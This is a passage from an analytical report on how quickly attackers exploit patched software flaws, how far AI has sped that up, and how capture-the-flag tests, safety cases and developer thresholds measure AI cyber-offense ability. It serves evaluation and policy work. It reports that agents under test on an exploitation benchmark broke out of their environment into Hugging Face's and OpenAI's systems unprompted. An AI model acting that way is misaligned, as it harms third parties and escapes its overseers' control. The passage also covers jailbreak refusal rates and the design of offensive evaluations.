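|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of CVE publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1–31 days later | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32–365 days later | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year later | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |

(The top row includes two flaws in each period that had no published CVE entry.)

The second row is the best sign in these data that n-day attacks have become faster. In six months of 2026, attackers exploited almost as many flaws 1 to 31 days after publication as in all of 2025. Among flaws first exploited after the day of publication, the share exploited within 31 days rose from 13% to 20%, a change too large to be due to chance.

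But the first two rows together account for 38% of the flaws in 2025 and 39% in 2026, so the share of attacks that came within a month hardly changed. Only the split within that month did. Attackers may have used fewer zero-days and more patches. Or CVE entries may have come out a little sooner, so that attacks that once would have come on or before the day of publication now come a few days after it. VulnCheck assigned CVE numbers to 34 of the 495 flaws as part of an effort to publish entries earlier.

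The median fell mainly because fewer of the flaws were more than a year old and more were between one month and one year old, as the last two rows show. A model that can turn a patch into an exploit overnight should have its clearest effect in the first days. Such a model could also make it worthwhile to attack older flaws that nobody had bothered with, but so could other changes. A third of the flaws were in content management systems, the programs behind many websites, a larger share than usual. Australia's signals intelligence agency had warned of a large campaign against such systems.

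VulnCheck also counted flaws by CVE publication date. About 200 of those published in the first half of 2026 were attacked within 31 days, about the same as in its figures for 2024 and 2025. The number of new CVE entries grew by 45% over the previous six months, while the number of newly exploited flaws grew by only 10%. VulnCheck cautions that evidence of attacks often emerges late, so the count for 2026 will probably grow.

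### Attacks that nobody counted

All these figures depend on someone noticing and reporting an attack. The study quoted by Schneier on Security found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before disclosure, 11 of which had not previously been known as zero-days. A later search can therefore change the recorded date of the first attack and whether it counts as a zero-day.

Metrick and colleagues used the date of the first reported attack on each flaw and considered their estimates conservative, since attacks may go unnoticed at first. Better detection can therefore shorten the recorded time to exploit even if attackers are no faster. If defenders used to notice attacks after 30 days and now notice them after five, the recorded time falls by 25 days. CPO Magazine suggests that such improvements may explain part of the fall in Mandiant's average.

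The companies also draw their data from different victims. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) uses its own investigations of targeted attacks, which one would expect to involve skilled groups with zero-days. VulnCheck collects reports from many organisations. In the first half of 2026, Patchstack, which covers WordPress add-ons, supplied 70 first reports, more than any other source. VulnCheck also runs deliberately vulnerable computers to attract attackers, and these recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws. Only 12 of those 61 were in CISA's catalogue. These differences help explain why 70% of the exploited flaws in Mandiant's sample for 2023 were zero-days, while Flashpoint found that more than 80% of those it tracked over four years were n-days.

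Statistics that count only the first attack on each flaw miss most n-day exploitation. If one group exploits a flaw as a zero-day and others exploit it later as an n-day, these statistics count it only as a zero-day. A North Korean group was exploiting CVE-2018-4878, a flaw in Adobe Flash, by September 2017. A Russian group began using it within eight days of its disclosure in 2018, and others followed within about a month. At least two groups exploited ToolShell, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server software, as a zero-day, and Mandiant saw three more exploit it after Microsoft released patches in late July.

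Later attacks can do most of the damage. In the study quoted by Schneier on Security, the number of attacks on a flaw grew by a factor of up to 100,000 after the flaw became public. A defender deciding how long it is safe to wait before patching needs to know when this growth begins, which none of the averages measure.

### How long organisations take to patch

A fast exploit does more harm when organisations are slow to update. The main figures come from the telecommunications company Verizon's annual data-breach report. In 2024, organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, while the median time until somebody detected an attack was five days (Hurley, 2024). In Verizon's 2026 report, as cited in The Hacker News, the median time to fix a flaw known to be under attack was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. Organisations fully patched only 26% of these flaws,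 and even the best closed 30% to 40% in the first week. Picus Security, which sells an alternative to relying on fast patching, wrote the Hacker News article and wrongly stated in it that Anthropic's public models wrote exploits with their safeguards on.

The median of 43 days probably makes patching look faster than it is, because it probably covers only completed repairs. If organisations never finish fixing most flaws, those flaws have no completion date to include in a median. Cyentia, a data-analysis company, distrusts nearly all statistics on average repair times for similar reasons, arguing that these averages can usually only be estimated.

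Attackers were already well ahead of the typical organisation before AI could write exploits. They exploited more than half of the 2023 n-days in Mandiant's data within a month of the patch. If an organisation patches after 43 days, an exploit that arrives on day 15 leaves it exposed for 28 days. If AI brings the exploit forward to day 1, the exposure grows by half, to 42 days. Faster exploits matter most to organisations that patch quickly. One that patches after seven days would have avoided the day-15 exploit, but is exposed to the day-1 exploit for six days.

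CISA has shortened its deadlines for fixing flaws. According to VulnCheck, a 2026 directive recommends fixing some within three days, depending on factors such as whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and whether the system is exposed to the internet. Few organisations now patch nearly that fast.

### How much of the change is due to AI

Most of the fall in Mandiant's average time from patch to attack came too early for AI to explain it. The average dropped from 63 days to five between 2018 and 2023, but the GPT-4 agent that exploited known flaws from their descriptions appeared only in 2024, and that year's models were far worse at writing exploits than those of 2026. The later fall to −7 days reflects attacks that began before a patch existed, so faster patch diffing cannot have taken the average below zero.

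AI also seems to have had little effect on the speed of n-day attacks in 2025. VulnCheck found almost the same timing as in 2024. Kutscher wrote that Mandiant did not consider 2025 "the year where breaches were the direct result of AI", and attributed the great majority of successful intrusions to ordinary human and organisational failures. Mandiant did find attackers using AI, but mostly to research targets, deceive people and write malware. One password-stealing program looked for AI tools on the victim's computer and used them to search for more secrets. None of these uses involves turning a patch into an exploit.

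AI may have had a small effect in the first half of 2026. At the 2025 rate, attackers would have exploited about 48 flaws between 1 and 31 days after publication, rather than 75. AI might account for some of the 27 extra, but so might earlier CVE entries or the campaign against website software. VulnCheck called the overall impact of AI "real but modest", based partly on 1,061 vulnerabilities that people had found with AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of these, or 1.3%, which is about the same rate as for other flaws. However, this rate reflects the use of AI to find vulnerabilities and is little evidence of how attackers wrote their exploits.

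Most of the people known to have built exploits quickly with AI are researchers. Anthropic's timed trials measured the time to a working exploit on a prepared test machine, not the time to an attack. PentesterLab's account of the Fastjson and wp2shell exploits does not separate the model's work from the work of the people using it.

VulnCheck's figures stop at the end of June 2026. By then, Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so few attackers can have had a model as good at writing exploits. GPT-6 Astra and the open-weight models that can exploit Firefox fixes came later, so data from the second half of the year would be the first to show any effect they had on attacks.

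## Threat models for which capture-the-flag scores say more, or less

Data on how attackers use a new model take months to arrive, so developers have to judge the model from tests before they release it. How much they can learn from a CTF score depends on the threat model: who might attack, what they would attack, what they know at the start and what they hope to gain. The table lists five threat models, from most to least like a CTF task. The second column leaves out exploitability because a patch doesn't conclusively show whether a bug can be exploited.

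| Threat model | Unknowns that a patch removes | Can the attacker rehearse on a copy? | Main work outside exploit development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising privileges on a system whose fix is public source code | Existence, location, confirmation, often part of the trigger | Yes | Getting an account on the machine |
| Mass attacks on unpatched internet-facing software | Existence, location, confirmation, often the whole trigger | Yes, apart from each victim's settings | Finding vulnerable servers and profiting from them |
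| Attacks built from compiled updates | Existence and most of confirmation; location only roughly | Usually | Delivery and avoiding security software |
| Attacks on rarely patched devices | The same, if the attacker can get the firmware | The device, but often not what it controls | Reaching the device and knowing what it does |
| Targeted intrusion into a fully patched organisation | None | The software, but not the organisation | Nearly everything |

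Xiao and colleagues say their timed trials left out finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection. An attacker who wants more than one machine also has to move through the victim's network. Xiao and colleagues think a shortage of experts has slowed exploit development more than it has slowed any of the steps they left out, so automating exploit development could help attackers even if the other steps get no easier.

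### Raising privileges on an open-source system

Suppose someone rents a small share of a Linux server and wants to read the other customers' files. The kernel developers have published a fix for a serious flaw, but the hosting company has not installed it, as happened with Copy Fail in April 2026. If the attacker recognises the change as a security fix, they can run the old and new kernels in virtual machines and check whether their exploit gains administrator rights on the old one.

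This is almost exactly a kernelCTF task, so CTF scores are most informative here. The main differences are that the server may run a slightly different kernel build, and a failed attempt may crash the server and alert its owner.

The match is so close partly because the attack covers only a small part of a typical intrusion. The attacker already has an account and only needs to raise its privileges, which in most intrusions is a step in the middle. Liu and colleagues describe a typical sequence in which an attacker finds a hidden page on a website, uses it to run commands on the web server, takes full control of that server, gets past its security software, and moves from machine to machine until they control the whole cluster.

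### Mass attacks on internet-facing software

Criminals who attack websites often don't care whose website it is. They can learn what to look for from a patch for a popular add-on, and in web software the new code often shows what request would trigger the flaw. They can also install the old version on their own computer and practise.

An attacker who targets many sites doesn't need a reliable exploit. If 10,000 sites run the old version and the exploit works on one in five, the attacker compromises 2,000 sites. A CTF score that counts a task as solved after one success in many attempts is therefore a fair measure of this attacker's ability, but it would overstate the ability of an attacker who gets only one chance.

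Finding victims is extra work, but attackers automated it long before AI agents. Liu and colleagues found that agents often missed hidden pages when exploring an unfamiliar site. The patch helps with this, because an attacker who has read it can look up the vulnerable page in their own copy of the software.

### Attacks built from compiled updates

An attacker who starts from a Windows update has to find the flaw without source code, but Claude Mythos Preview did this within hours in the June 2026 trials. The attacker can easily practice on Windows because anyone can get a copy. Firmware for a company firewall may run only on the maker's hardware, so the attacker may have to buy a firewall to practice on.

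Office computers usually run software that watches for suspicious programs, but few CTF tasks include it. Liu and colleagues put antivirus programs, simulated defenders and honeypots (decoy machines that expose intruders) into some of their test networks. Agents sometimes altered their attack code to get past the defences, but they also entered honeypots and left other signs that would have warned a defender. An agent can make these mistakes in an ordinary CTF task and still get full marks.

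### Rarely patched devices

According to Xiao and colleagues, n-days have done most of their harm to systems that are slow or difficult to patch, such as industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected household devices. Owners may have to wait for a planned shutdown to install an update, or for the manufacturer to supply new firmware.

Developing exploits faster makes little difference to a device that is rarely updated. If the device goes two years without an update, an exploit that is ready after one day instead of 30 lengthens its exposure from 700 days to 729, or by 4%. Cheaper exploits matter more, because they make it worthwhile to attack obscure products.

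An attacker can buy a home router and practise on it, so attacking one may be quite like a CTF task. Attacking a power station is less like one, because the attacker might obtain the same model of controller but not the machinery it runs, and in the real plant the controller probably sits behind other systems. CyberGym, ExploitGym and ExploitBench include no industrial or medical devices, so the ranking of these attacks is based on reasoning rather than data.

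### A fully patched organisation

A spy who wants one company's designs can't switch to an easier victim. If the company has installed every update, the spy needs a zero-day or another way in, such as a stolen password or an employee who opens a malicious file. CTF scores are least informative about this kind of attack.

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes a private benchmark, based on real incidents, for attacks of this length. The test networks contain simulated employees the agent can try to deceive, meeting recordings from which it must extract login details, and monitoring tools that respond to its actions. The agent must remember which passwords open which machines and judge when going further would raise an alarm. Irregular reports that models commonly do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to carry them out in sequence or recover from their own mistakes. It concludes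 that tests of separate tasks underestimate the risk, but the opposite seems true, since a test that hides these failures would make a model look more dangerous than it is.

Developing a zero-day exploit is becoming less of an obstacle. Besides the browser attack described earlier, GPT-6 Astra combined several new flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary account full control, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). A spy with such a model would still have to get somebody to open a malicious web page and then work inside the network unnoticed.

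### A safety case built on CTF tasks

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. The nuclear and aviation industries have used them for years. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out what one would look like for a developer who argues that a model is unable to give serious help with cyberattacks:

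1. The developer claims that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. The developer breaks this claim into threat models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. The worked example is a technical person without security training who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.
3. For each threat model, the developer chooses proxy tasks. The example has one set of CTF tasks for finding vulnerabilities and another for exploiting them. The pass marks reflect what more skilled attackers could do.
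4. The developer shows that the model stays below the pass marks and that the tests brought out its full ability.

Goemans and colleagues recommend testing at least the easiest threat models, because a model that can't help with basic attacks is unlikely to help with advanced ones. By that rule, evaluators should test n-day attacks before zero-day attacks, because n-day attacks are easier and a model will probably become useful for them sooner.

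Keeping CTF tasks that test finding vulnerabilities separate from those that test exploiting them also matters for n-days. A model that is bad at finding vulnerabilities may still be dangerous when used by someone who has a patch, since the patch reveals most of what the model would otherwise have to find. An argument that a model can't exploit n-days therefore has to rest on its results on the exploitation tasks.

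The template lists ways the argument could fail. One is that a developer who wants to release a model has a commercial reason to choose tasks the model does badly on. Goemans and colleagues suggest having outsiders check the choice of tasks.

### Developers' thresholds

Developers also publish thresholds, descriptions of abilities that call for stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares those of the industry group's members, and finds that nearly every company treats zero-day discovery as a major marker. These are the thresholds of three of them:

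| Threshold | Ability | Could known flaws be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Possibly |
| OpenAI, Critical | Building zero-day exploits of all severity levels for many hardened critical systems without human help, or planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | Not under the zero-day condition |
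| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Helping with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Yes, if the harm is severe enough |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold | – |

The Google wording dates from January 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, still treats help with cyberattacks as a misuse risk that needs a threshold. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* explains the company's High threshold as the ability to build working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or to give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions, although the threshold's own wording seems broad enough to cover known flaws.

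The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems, and one for automated research. It has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, but they prompted more of the changes in Anthropic's August risk report than any other subject, according to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

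Thresholds based on zero-days can miss attacks like WannaCry, which used a flaw that Microsoft had already patched. A model that helped a beginner launch a similar attack could cross Google's threshold, which depends on the harm, but it would not meet the zero-day condition in OpenAI's Critical threshold. It is unclear whether the model would meet OpenAI's High threshold, because the attack needed neither a zero-day nor a stealthy intrusion. This gap is odd because the Frontier Model Forum finds that most thresholds concern help for unskilled attackers, who probably stand to gain a lot from ready-made n-day exploits.

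Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said it could no longer rule out that Astra was Critical. All its earlier models had been High at most. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. The evidence included a perfect score on the known flaws in ExploitBench, but only the zero-day attacks matched the threshold's wording.

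OpenAI therefore now argues that its safeguards will prevent its best model from doing serious harm, which Goemans and colleagues call a control argument. It no longer argues that the model is unable to do such harm. Inability arguments still matter for weaker models, especially open-weight ones, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't withdraw a model once people have copied it. The thresholds may soon change, because OpenAI is rewriting its framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

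### What failure on CTF tasks rules out

Anthropic's rule-out evaluations are based on the reasoning that a model unable to exploit a flaw in a small practice program is unlikely to exploit one in Windows, even with the patch. An attacker looking for zero-days can search hundreds of programs over several months and use whichever flaw turns out to be easiest, so failure on the practice program isn't necessarily stronger evidence against zero-day attacks, even though they require the same steps plus a search.

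Suppose a model fails all 40 tasks in a CTF suite, with one attempt at each. Its true success rate could still be about 7%, because a model that good would fail all 40 about one time in 20. Now suppose that its success rate against real software is only 1% per target. If the targets are independent, the chance of at least one success against N of them is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^N.

An attacker who needs one particular patched flaw has a 1% chance of success. One who can use any of a month's 30 patches has a 26% chance, and one who searches 500 programs for zero-days has a 99% chance. A low CTF score is therefore more reassuring about attackers who need a particular flaw than about those who can try many targets.

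The n-day attacker also has a deadline, since victims will eventually install the update. An evaluator can give a model the same few days, but would find it much harder to match a search that runs for months on thousands of computers.

Failure is still weak evidence if the evaluator didn't draw out the model's full ability. According to Goemans and colleagues, a thorough attempt involves improving the prompts, tools and agent software, and training the model further on similar tasks, until more changes stop helping. A beginner would do little of this, but a government might do all of it and also train the model on a secret collection of vulnerabilities. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the pass mark low enough to leave a margin for ability the evaluator missed. That margin may have to be large, because better organisation of the agents nearly doubled GLM-5.2's score on CVE-Bench, and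 extra time let the models in Fujiwara and colleagues' study solve many more CTF tasks.

As the CyberBench scores showed, refusals should not count as failures, because an inability argument is about what the model can't do even without safeguards. GPT-6 Astra is a more capable hacker than GPT-5.6 Sol, but in OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests and Sol refused 59%.

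### What success does not establish

A high score on CTF or n-day tasks is good evidence that a model can produce an exploit, but a complete attack takes more than an exploit. GPT-5.5 triggered 82% of the flaws in CyberGym but achieved only 32% of the goals in Liu and colleagues' simulated company networks, where it started with a way in. The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining several kinds of test before deciding that a model has crossed a threshold. It notes that even simulated networks, which are more realistic than CTF tasks, often have no defenders.

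However, the remaining steps are not a dependable barrier. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, an exploitation test, broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and that they also compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. The safeguards were deliberately weak, and Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. One incident can't show how often an agent would succeed against an alert defender, but it does show that a model tested only on exploits may be able to do much more.

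### How much risk n-day ability adds

N-day tests may overstate the risk that a new model adds, because many known flaws already have public exploits that attackers can download for free. Google similarly reasons that releasing a model probably adds little risk if equally capable models with few safeguards are already public. Defenders can also use new models. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", in which AI can give defenders a meaningful advantage.

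The point about public exploits is strong for old flaws but much weaker in the first days after a patch, when there is often no exploit to download, as with Citrix Bleed.

Google's reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every developer relied on it, each could cite the others as a reason not to add safeguards, and none would add them. Google acknowledges that some safeguards are much less useful unless the whole industry adopts them. Anthropic gives a similar reason for separating what it will do alone from what it recommends to all developers.

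Defenders also gain less from AI against n-days than against zero-days. A defender's model may find a zero-day first, so the developers can fix it before anyone attacks. An n-day already has a fix, and the problem is installing it. AI can help test an update, but a hospital still has to take its scanner out of service to install it. Xiao and colleagues think a more lasting solution is to reduce the number of exploitable bugs by rewriting important components in programming languages that prevent memory errors and adding mitigations that block whole classes of attack. That will take time, and OpenAI itself expects the defenders' window to be brief.

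Researchers could measure the added risk directly. For a patch released on day 0, the ability that a model adds by day t is

A(t) = P(exploit by day t with the model) − P(exploit by day t without it),

where the attacker without the model can still use public exploits, older models and a search engine. For a flaw with a reliable public exploit, A(t) would be close to zero. For a fresh patch it could be large at first and then shrink as public exploits appear. Experiments with human participants could estimate it, but Goemans and colleagues warn that they are expensive and that volunteers may not behave like real attackers.

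### A better n-day test

An n-day test used to support an inability argument should use patches released after the model's training data ended, ideally within the past few days. This is risky because each success produces a working attack on software that many people have not yet updated. Xiao and colleagues used older patches for this reason. An evaluator could instead run the test immediately on an isolated network and keep the exploits secret until most users have updated. After the Hugging Face breach, the evaluator would need to check that isolation carefully.

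The agent should get what an attacker would have when the fix is released: both versions of the program, the public advisory and ordinary tools. It should not get a crash report or proof of concept that only the developers have. If the developers published their own test with the fix, the agent should get that too. For open-source software, some of the changes should be unrelated to security, so that the agent has to recognise the silent fixes.

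The target should be the version people use, with the normal mitigations on. The evaluator should run each exploit several times on fresh machines, as Google does for v8CTF, and report how often it works.

Some of the flaws should be unexploitable, to test whether the agent gives up when it should. Proving that no exploit exists is hard, but experts can sometimes show that a flaw is harmless, as in the Varnish example.

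The evaluator should publish the share of flaws exploited within an hour, a day and a week, and the full cost, including failed attempts. A developer could then make a claim that others can check. For example, a model that exploits none of 60 newly patched Windows flaws, with a week and a stated budget for each, probably has a success rate below 5% under those conditions. The developer would have to repeat the test whenever better agent software or cheaper computing let an attacker do more with the same budget.
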